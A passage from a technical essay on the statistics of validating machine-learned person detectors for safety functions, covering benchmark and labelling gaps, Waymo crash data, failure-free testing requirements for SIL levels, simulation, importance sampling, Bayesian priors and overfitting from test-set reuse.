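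Benchmarks can also leave out the pedestrians most at risk. Feifel and colleagues show a group crossing right in front of an automated vehicle. The standard CityPersons test excludes one of them, who is standing directly in the vehicle's path, because it selects pedestrians only by their height in pixels and the visible share of their bounding box. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop on a slippery road. At that distance a pedestrian is about 190 pixels tall in these images, so they assess clearly visible pedestrians at least that tall as a separate group.

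One scene in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) contains nine objects. The detector found five and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100 per cent. Two of the four objects it missed posed no danger, but another was a cyclist whom a collision would probably have killed. The paper's safety score for the scene is zero. A detector that missed only this cyclist would score much better on a benchmark but be just as dangerous to the cyclist.

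Training makes this pattern more likely. According to the National Academies, statistical learning keeps the overall error rate low by improving performance on common cases while worsening it on rare ones. People lying on a track or crouching behind a pallet are rare in most image collections, and they are less able to get out of the way than people who are walking. Because some misses are harmless, the overall miss rate may overstate the danger by about a factor of ten, but there is no similar limit on how far it can understate the danger in a rare condition.

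Human assessors do not reliably separate a detector's accuracy from the danger people are in. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants rated a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. Participants were told that the AI could not judge whether anyone was at risk, but their ratings still depended most on where people stood in relation to the tracks. Someone auditing a detector therefore needs separate miss rates for everyone and for people in danger.

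### Errors in the labels

Every miss rate above relies on annotators to mark the people in the images, and annotators make mistakes too. If an annotator and the network both overlook a person, the test cannot count the miss. Suppose annotators overlook one person in 1,000. A network that finds everybody they marked has a measured miss rate of zero, but its true miss rate could be as high as 10⁻³. A rate that high is quite plausible, because the small, dark or half-hidden figures that annotators overlook are also difficult for networks. A SIL 3 claim at ten demands an hour would require annotators to overlook no more than one person in 200 million.

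Annotators can also mark a person where there is none, perhaps because a coat on a hook looks like one. The test then counts a miss when the network correctly detects no one. If one label in 1,000 is wrong in this way, a perfect detector will have a measured miss rate of 0.1 per cent. Developers can correct these labels by checking every apparent miss by hand, but this check will not reveal people whom both the annotator and the network overlooked, because the test records no miss for them.

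When Bätz and colleagues surveyed existing railway data, they left one collection of 22,302 pedestrian images out of their comparison because its labels were systematically incomplete in all 135 scenes. In their own collection, annotators may mark an object as "ignore" when they are unsure what it is. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but a train's safety function has to deal with unclear shapes on the track.

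A network can learn errors from the rules used to label its training images. In the older dataset RailSem19, annotators generally labelled plants growing between the rails as track. Bätz and colleagues trained a network on those labels and tested it on 65 images in which they had labelled such plants as vegetation. For low plants between the rails, the overlap between the network's output and the correct area was 0.1 per cent. The same type of network reached 39.9 per cent after training on the new labels. Testing the first network against labels that followed the old rule would not have revealed its error.

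Staged recordings avoid some of these problems, because whoever stages a scene knows who is standing where. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) recorded 12,205 frames with 33,556 labelled people for *RailGoerl24* at a railway test centre in Görlitz, Germany. But all the images come from one site, and many show the same people from one frame to the next. Even with perfect labels and no repetition, a single miss among 33,556 people would be a miss rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 600 times the rate allowed at SIL 2 with ten demands an hour.

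### The crash record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide evidence from actual use, and far more of it than any benchmark. By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's taxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance, using police reports and mileage data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and, for injury crashes as a whole, for the estimated 32 per cent not reported to the police.

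Converting crashes per mile into crashes per hour requires an average speed, which Waymo's safety page does not give. At an assumed 15 miles an hour, including stops, the cars drove for about 18 million hours.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Driverless cars | Expected with human drivers | Driverless rate per hour | Human rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
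| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Independent work also finds fewer crashes, though not always by as much. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles, using data from 2021 to 2024. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers in only one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles that found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes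 overall, close to the 82 per cent reduction in the latest data.

The cars do far better than the benchmark results suggest. If each car met ten pedestrians an hour whom it would have hit without reacting, there would have been about 181 million such encounters, and the seven injury crashes would amount to one in 26 million. The ten is a guess, and pedestrians also jump out of the way, so the cars may fail to react much more often than this. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, the rate would be one in 260,000, far below the one pedestrian in 12 that the CityPersons network missed. A car sees the same pedestrian many times through several kinds of sensor, and it can slow down for a shape it has not yet recognised.

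The rate of serious-injury crashes falls within the SIL 2 band for any assumed average speed between 10 and 25 miles an hour, but this does not show that the cars meet SIL 2. With only three such crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. More fundamentally, PFH measures dangerous failures of one safety function, while the crash record counts injuries in crashes involving the whole car. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back, the function has failed dangerously, but the failure does not appear in the record. The record also includes crashes caused entirely by other drivers.

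A dangerous fault can stay out of the crash record if it causes no collision. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Neither incident caused a collision or an injury, but on 11 November the state barred the company from driverless freeway operation and called it an "imminent hazard to public safety".

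Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones. This looks like a systematic failure, triggered by a condition rare in ordinary driving. The company's comparison would not have revealed it, because the human figures in it cover only surface streets. Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 271 million miles were therefore driven by cars that differ from those on the road today.

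### Comparison with human drivers

How hard it is to do better than human drivers depends on which drivers are used for comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo's own benchmark includes drunk drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. The comparison also depends on the roads, and Quartz (2026) notes that the taxis in the record drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

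A SIL sets an absolute limit, but the level that human drivers appear to meet depends on which outcome one counts. In the table above, they fall in the SIL 1 band for serious injuries and miss SIL 1 for injuries of any kind. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour on all roads, that is about 3 to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

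Before release, Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to claim that its cars are safe enough. It then uses the crash record as a check on that claim rather than as proof. The learned detector for the robot arm at Fraunhofer would replace a light barrier or a cage, so the relevant comparison is with those safeguards rather than with people, and the detector has to match the protection they already provide.

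## How much failure-free testing a claim needs

No published detector comes near a miss rate of one in 200 million people. If a developer built one that good, safety assessors would still need evidence of its miss rate, and the simplest evidence is a long test in which the detector misses nobody.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability p, and each encounter is independent of the others. It gets through n encounters without a miss with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. With a miss rate of one in 1,000, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 encounters and a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000. A clean run of 3,000 is therefore good evidence against a miss rate that high. Testers who accept a 5 per cent chance of being fooled speak of 95 per cent confidence, and the number of encounters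 they need follows from

e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

The same rule works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate. At 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the car standard ISO 21448 contains the same formula but sets no minimum confidence. The standard's example uses 67 per cent confidence, which reduces the 3 to 1.1.

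The 95 per cent figure means that a detector exactly at the limit would pass one test in 20 by luck. It is not the probability that a detector that passed meets the limit, which also depends on how likely the detector was to meet it before the test.

The table applies the rule to the PFH limits. The last two columns are for 95 per cent confidence and equipment that runs day and night.

| SIL | PFH limit | Failure-free hours, 95% | Failure-free hours, 99% | One unit | 1,000 units |
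|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 342 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 3,425 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 34,250 years | 34 years |

At SIL 3, a fleet of 1,000 forklifts would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 3.4 years of continuous operation, or 15 years if each forklift worked 2,000 hours a year. At ten demands an hour for each forklift, the test would include 300 million encounters with people. The reactor shutdown needs only 3,000 successful demands for the same SIL. If the learned component may use only half of the allowed failure limit, its test takes twice as long. A perfect score on the 33,556 labelled people in the RailGoerl24 images would support a claim of only one miss in about 11,000, even if they were all independent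 samples.

Sources disagree about how much failure-free testing SIL 1 needs. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives 3 × 10⁵ hours at 95 per cent confidence, as in the table. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives 3 × 10⁶ hours at 95 per cent but only 4.6 × 10⁵ at 99 per cent. That cannot be right, because higher confidence always takes more testing. The annex's other figures are ten times Ladkin's because they are based on the strict end of each band, so the 99 per cent figure should probably be 4.6 × 10⁶. The SIL 1 limit is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which requires just under 300,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence. Testing for 3 million hours without failure would show a rate below 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence, which is SIL 2.

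A detector whose failure rate only just meets the claimed limit will almost certainly fail the test. A detector with half that failure rate passes 22 per cent of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a detector needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the claimed limit.

### When the detector fails during the test

Suppose the detector misses one person in the last week of a 30-million-hour test. If x failures are expected, the probability of at most one is e^(−x)(1 + x), which falls to 5 per cent at x = 4.7. Testers can then claim an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.7 divided by the hours of testing, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the one miss lowers the result from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

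Testers may allow one failure only if they plan for it from the start, and the SIL 3 test then takes 47 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending a failed test gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If testers were willing to extend the test to 47 million hours after one failure, a detector exactly at the limit would pass 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Sequential tests avoid this problem by specifying in advance how much more testing a system needs after each failure. But they hardly shorten the test for a system that never fails. Betschinske and colleagues' formula shows that, at 99 per cent confidence, the best-known sequential test requires less testing of such a system than the zero-failure rule only if testers accept a chance of about 92 per cent or more of rejecting a system that deserves to pass.

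In practice developers will want to correct the fault, and the count then goes back to zero. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that each ran for 10,000 hours. One never failed, while the other failed ten times and had all ten faults corrected. Neither has a known fault, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to keep failing in new ways. Correcting a fault or retraining a network can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

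### The limits of testing alone

Two papers from 1993 worked out what this means for aircraft, where the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

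They use Bayesian statistics, which starts from an assessor's belief about the failure rate before the test (the prior) and updates it with the results. They describe the prior by a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

An assessor with no prior opinion can treat all failure rates as equally likely, which means setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. A system must have run for a billion hours without failing to have a 50 per cent chance of lasting another billion.

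An assessor with a strong prior opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor put that chance at 45.8 per cent before the test, so the test added about four percentage points.

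Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion with classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, which is where SIL 3 begins. Their main example is a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

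They also examine reliability growth models, which predict a program's failure rate from how that rate fell as programmers removed earlier bugs. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

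The two papers show that testing alone cannot demonstrate such low failure rates before a system enters service, but such systems could still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that even if engineers built a system this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

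Later authors often cited the paper for a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they never gave one. The lowest failure rate that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. A company with 1,000 machines, for example, could complete the test for SIL 1 in two weeks if no failures occurred.

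### Test mileage for cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025). American drivers have about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, at the low end of recent estimates. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' fatal crash rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 3 ÷ (1.1 × 10⁻⁸), or about 272 million miles, without a fatal crash. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

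Kalra and Paddock also considered tests in which crashes do occur, which take far longer if the company wants to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose the cars' true rate of fatal crashes is 20 per cent lower. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 55 fatal crashes and the cars about 44. The cars' figure could easily differ by ten through chance, so even after 5 billion miles the company has only about an even chance of showing the difference.

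Waymo's 271 million driverless miles almost exactly match the distance in the first calculation, but they are not a test of any one version of the software.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs far more samples

Pai's figure of more than 26,000 test images for the No Entry signs comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an error rate measured on n independent samples is more than ε away from the true one. If testers accept a probability of δ, they need

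n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

As a precaution, Pai uses only half of the margin between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. The result is 7.6 ÷ 0.000288, or 26,393 images. Pai calls this number pessimistic and suggests approximating the binomial distribution with a normal one, which would reduce it to about 6,800.

For a target of 10⁻⁷ the inequality is useless. Its one-sided version, as *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) gives it, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured error rate. Even if the detector misses nobody, the margin alone has to be below 10⁻⁷. At 95 per cent confidence that takes

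n = 3 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁴) = 1.5 × 10¹⁴ samples.

The zero-failure rule needs 3 × 10⁷ samples, five million times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every error rate, including 50 per cent, where measured rates vary most from one set of samples to another. Measured rates vary much less when errors are rare, and the zero-failure rule relies on this. If the target becomes ten times stricter, the rule needs ten times as many samples and Hoeffding's inequality needs 100 times as many.

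Both formulas apply only if developers did not train the detector on the test data. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* also gives a bound for classifiers tested on their own training data, but only for those that separate two classes with a flat boundary. For such a classifier with ten input measurements, a million examples still leave a margin of 3.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and a neural network is far more complex.

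### What the zero-failure rule assumes

The rule applies only if the software stays unchanged, the test demands are independent and resemble those in use, and testers notice every failure. Ladkin insists on applying these conditions strictly. He describes a case where developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation in any way. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Testing without a jammer would not have revealed this dependence, however many failure-free hours it accumulated.

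Ladkin also considers a company that wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function because it has logged 100 million failure-free hours, three times the requirement. However, an operating system keeps information in memory from start-up to shutdown, so each full run counts as only one trial. The exact sequence of inputs in a run hardly ever repeats, and the company cannot show that future runs will resemble past ones.

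A person detector with frozen weights has less of a problem with memory, but its encounters within a shift are still not independent. In the extreme case, it either sees all 80 people in an eight-hour shift or misses all of them. The shift then counts as only one encounter, and the SIL 3 test takes 80 times as long, or 2.4 billion hours. Running many copies at once doesn't solve this. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence about whether one copy can run for two hours.

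Testers may also overlook misses that hurt nobody or that the labels do not show. If they notice only half of all misses, a clean test supports a limit twice as high as the rule gives. If they never notice a particular kind of miss, the test provides no evidence about that kind.

### Faster testing and simulation

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving. They found shortcomings in all of them and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

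The most obvious way to shorten the testing is to run it faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate the saving for a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. Testing still takes 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second, but 16 months if it receives one a day. They doubt that this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually need longer to process each input and somebody has to check every answer.

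The forklift's detector has only ten demands an hour. If a computer could replay each encounter in a tenth of a second, it would finish 300 million in 347 days, and 100 computers would finish them in three and a half days, so computing time is no longer the obstacle. But at ten encounters an hour, forklifts with cameras would need 30 million hours to record that many, as long as the original test. Developers could reuse the recordings for later versions, though repeated use of the same tests causes other problems.

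Simulating encounters would remove the need to record real ones. But as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, cheap computing shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. Simulated people may also be easier to detect than real ones.

Zhao and colleagues propose measuring this difference and illustrate the method with invented figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). They want to be 95 per cent confident that the two rates agree to within two percentage points, but the data give only 83 per cent confidence. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91 per cent. The simulator meets the 95 per cent requirement only after its developers improve it. They then run 50,000 simulations and, allowing for a gap of up to two points between the simulated and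 real rates, conclude that the real rate lies between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent.

The 500 real scenarios alone put the rate between 1.8 and 5.0 per cent, and adding the simulations hardly changed the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety. For a target of 10⁻⁷, the simulator would have to match reality to within about 10⁻⁷, and checking that would take as many real encounters as the simulator was meant to replace.

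### Concentrating on difficult cases

Importance sampling makes rare, difficult cases more common in the test and weights each result to correct for this. Suppose one person in 1,000 whom the forklift meets is crouching, and testers stage half of their encounters with crouching people. Each crouching encounter counts for 0.002 of an ordinary encounter. If the detector only misses people who crouch, one miss in 100 million ordinary encounters is equivalent to one miss in 100,000 encounters with crouching people. Testers can show this with 300,000 failure-free encounters with crouching people instead of 300 million ordinary ones.

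This saving assumes that the detector never misses anyone standing up. Standing people make up 99.9 per cent of encounters, so without that assumption testers must still show a miss rate of about one in 100 million for them, and the saving disappears. Importance sampling is therefore most useful to testers who already know where the failures are. Researchers use it in simulations of automated driving, but Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had used it to justify a specific reduction in road testing. Roads have so many features that it is hard to say how much more often each kind of difficulty occurs on a test route than in normal driving.

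Scenario-based testing, which the car industry prefers to driving huge distances, divides the possible situations into types and tests each one. Completing all the tests does not give a failure rate, because a type that fails often may hardly ever occur in use. Zhao and colleagues supply the missing step:

overall failure rate = Σ (failure rate in type i × share of type i in actual use).

This gives scenario testing a statistical basis, but it requires knowing how often each type of scenario occurs, and common types still need about as many tests as before.

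Scenario tests can also be worse than random tests at finding faults. Suppose testers can run 1,000 tests, either on random encounters or split equally among ten types of encounter. One fault causes the detector to miss one person in 1,000 overall, all in the same type. Random tests have a 63 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If the affected type makes up 1 per cent of encounters, the 100 tests of that type are almost certain to reveal it. If it makes up half of all encounters, they have only an 18 per cent chance, because the other 900 tests cover types that the fault doesn't affect.

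Some faults cause failures so rarely that neither approach is likely to find them. In large IBM programs, many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, and Zhao and colleagues put it at more than 60 per cent. Five such faults in one program are enough to exceed the SIL 3 limit.

### Using prior evidence

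Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them take that into account. But the choice of prior can shorten the test without any evidence to justify it. Treating all failure rates as equally likely gives the usual 3/p at 95 per cent, while Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that favours very low rates, gives 1.9/p. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is an accepted way to turn engineering knowledge into a prior.

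Conservative Bayesian inference asks assessors for less. They state only what their evidence supports, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives the example of new airliner models that regulators have certified to have at most one accident in 10 million flights. If 90 per cent of models meet this and 10 per cent have one accident in 100 flights, the risk on a new model is

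0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the 10 per cent doubt about the main claim. A backup argument that the model has at most one accident in 10,000 flights, even if the main claim is wrong, would reduce the risk to about 10⁻⁵. Accident-free flights reduce it further, so evidence gathered in service is also valuable.

For the forklift's detector, the method can save a lot of testing. Suppose assessors are 90 per cent confident that it misses at most one person in 10 million, which is the whole SIL 2 limit at ten demands an hour, and they know nothing about how the remaining 10 per cent of probability is distributed. In the worst case, that probability falls on a miss rate low enough for the detector to pass the test but high enough to do harm. Even then, after 390,000 encounters without a miss, the expected miss rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. Assessors who treated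 all miss rates as equally likely would need 5 million encounters to reach the same bound. Assessors with only 50 per cent confidence would need 2.8 million, so a weak prior saves much less testing.

The 90 per cent figure itself needs supporting evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who knows only that a development method succeeded in all n earlier projects. The chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which reaches 90 per cent after eight successes. That would take eight earlier person detectors, each known to miss fewer than one person in 10 million, but the best published miss rate is about one in 12.

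## How development fits a component to its test scenarios

A fleet of forklifts takes years to record encounters with people, but replaying them takes only days, so developers will want to test every version of the detector on the same recordings. Each time they change the detector in response to a result, some information about the recordings passes into it. After enough rounds, the detector may do well on these encounters without having improved on any others. This is **overfitting to test scenarios**, and it can happen even when the developers are honest.

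### How test results stop predicting performance in service

The most direct way to fit a component to its test scenarios is to train on them. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately trained networks on test data to see how much they could memorise, and every network scored 100 per cent on both image benchmarks. Developers can also do this by accident. If they divide the frames of a collection such as RailGoerl24 at random, they will train on one picture of a person and test on an almost identical one. To avoid this, they need to reserve whole recordings, and preferably whole sites, for testing.

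Developers can overfit to test images without training on them, by producing several versions of a network and keeping the one with the best test score. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the official example for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building networks, does this. It scores the network after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version, using images on which researchers often also report their final results. That version scores highest partly because it is better and partly by chance, and the part due to chance does not carry over to a warehouse.

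Retraining on failures has a stronger effect. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, recommend searching for images that a component handles badly and using them to improve the next version. They tried the search on a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks, and measured performance fell in both cases, as intended. The search is a good way to find faults, but a better score on the same images after retraining is weak evidence that the component will perform better on other images.

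Suppose a detector always misses people in 200 unusual situations, each of which makes up one encounter in 100,000. Overall, it misses one person in 500. A test of 3,000 encounters will include about six of these situations. The developers add images of those six to the training data, the new version handles them, and the same test now shows no misses. By the zero-failure rule, that would support a claim that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. But 194 situations remain, so the true rate is one in 515. On 3,000 new encounters, this version would have a 0.3 per cent chance of producing no misses.

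Manufacturers can also tune a product to a published test. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, used to test braking behind another braking car in only four variants, with one pair of speeds, one impact location, two following distances and two rates of braking. Palao, Schram and colleagues warn in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that cars optimised for such narrow tests may score highly but perform worse when the scenario changes in small, realistic ways. Euro NCAP's laboratories had seen cars behave inconsistently after minor deviations from the test.

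A simulator introduces regularities that the real world lacks. If every simulated person has a slightly sharper outline than a real one, a network can learn to detect the outline. It will then do well even in new scenarios from the same simulator, so testing on them will not reveal the problem. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) notes that a search for dangerous scenarios in simulation can find only dangers that depend on the chosen parameters and that the simulator computes accurately. For example, simulated tests cannot show the effect of dust on the lens if nobody has modelled it.

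### Twenty attempts at one test

Suppose developers retrain a detector 20 times from different random starting weights, and every version misses one person in 1,000. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 encounters, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the developers submit only the version that passed, the assessor sees 3,000 encounters without a miss, just as after a single honest test. But with repeated attempts, a detector whose miss rate is at the limit passes 64 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent, so the claim of 95 per cent confidence is not valid.

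This assumes that the versions pass or fail independently. Versions trained on the same data share many weaknesses, and if they all missed exactly the same people, the chance would stay at 5 per cent. The real figure is somewhere in between. An assessor who does not know how similar the versions are can divide the accepted 5 per cent by the number of attempts, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. Each of the 20 versions may then have at most a 0.25 per cent chance of passing by luck, which requires

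n = ln(20 / 0.05) / p ≈ 6 / p.

When developers select the best of 20 versions, the test must be twice as long, at 6,000 encounters. If they have run only 3,000, they can claim a miss rate of one in 500. For a SIL 3 target, 30 million failure-free hours from the selected version support a limit no lower than 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which meets only SIL 2.

### Why a reused test loses its validity

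The correction is enough if the developers settle on all 20 versions in advance, but generally not if they study each result before building the next version. Once they have adjusted the detector to the test encounters, those encounters are no longer a random sample for that detector. The study of this problem is called **adaptive data analysis**. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual guarantee for a test set becomes exponentially worse in the number of questions when each question may depend on earlier answers.

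Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show the effect with pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can predict such labels correctly more than half the time. They picked 500 measurements that happened to correlate with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier that combined those 500 by vote. Checking which correlations held up was their only use of the test set before the final score. The classifier was right 63 per cent of the time on both the training set and the test set, but only half the time on new data.

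Their remedy is the **reusable holdout** ("holdout" is another word for a test set). Developers have full access to the training data but can query the test set only through a program. For each query, such as a detector's miss rate, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training figure, so the developers learn nothing about the test set except that the two figures agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the test figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

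Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, all answers to m questions are within τ of the truth until the budget runs out. For a small budget, the number of test samples must be at least about

n = constant × B × ln(m/β) / τ².

The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so developers can ask a great many. In the coin-toss experiment, the method prevented the overfitting.

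At very low error rates, however, the formula is as useless as Hoeffding's inequality, because the number of samples it requires grows with 1/τ². With τ at 10⁻⁷, 20 questions, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one, it gives 6 × 10¹⁴ samples before the constant is included, 20 million times as many as the zero-failure rule. The constant in the proof raises this to about 10¹⁸, though Dwork and colleagues do not intend that constant for direct use.

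They also describe a less demanding method that reports only whether a version passed. The chance of a wrong pass is then at most the chance for a version chosen in advance, multiplied by the number of histories of results that could have led to it. If testing ends at the first pass, the only possible history before it is a string of fails. The developers could therefore have written down all 20 versions beforehand, so the simple correction is valid in this case.

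Reusing the same test after a pass, as a company would for successive releases, takes more data. Development can go one of two ways after each result. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), count 2ᵀ − 1 versions that could arise over T tests, or about a million for 20 tests. The table applies these counts to the zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence overall. Its last column is for a detector that may use the whole SIL 3 limit and receives ten demands an hour.

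| Arrangement | Versions to allow for | Encounters, limit 1 in 1,000 | Encounters, SIL 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, one test | 1 | 3,000 | 300 million |
| Up to 20 versions, same test, stop at first pass | 20 | 6,000 | 600 million |
| 20 releases, same test, only pass or fail reported | 1,048,575 | 17,000 | 1.7 billion |
| 20 releases, new test each time | 20 | 120,000 in total | 12 billion in total |

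Feng and colleagues consider the correction in the third row too strict, because successive versions are usually similar, and they develop procedures that approve more of the good versions. All the figures for reused tests hold only if the developers learn nothing but "pass" or "fail". If they see a video of the person the detector missed, the count no longer holds, because they could have been shown any of an enormous number of videos.

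### The reassuring evidence from public benchmarks

The best-known image benchmarks have held up better than theory predicts, which is that they should have become useless years ago because thousands of papers report results on them. When researchers collected new test images for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, but mainly because the new images differed from the old ones, and the networks that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) also cites an analysis of over 100 contests on the machine-learning platform Kaggle, where entrants saw their scores on one test set during the contest and the organisers ranked them on another at the end. It found little sign of severe overfitting. One exception, described in *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), is a brain tumour contest in which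 the two sets of scores were on entirely different scales.

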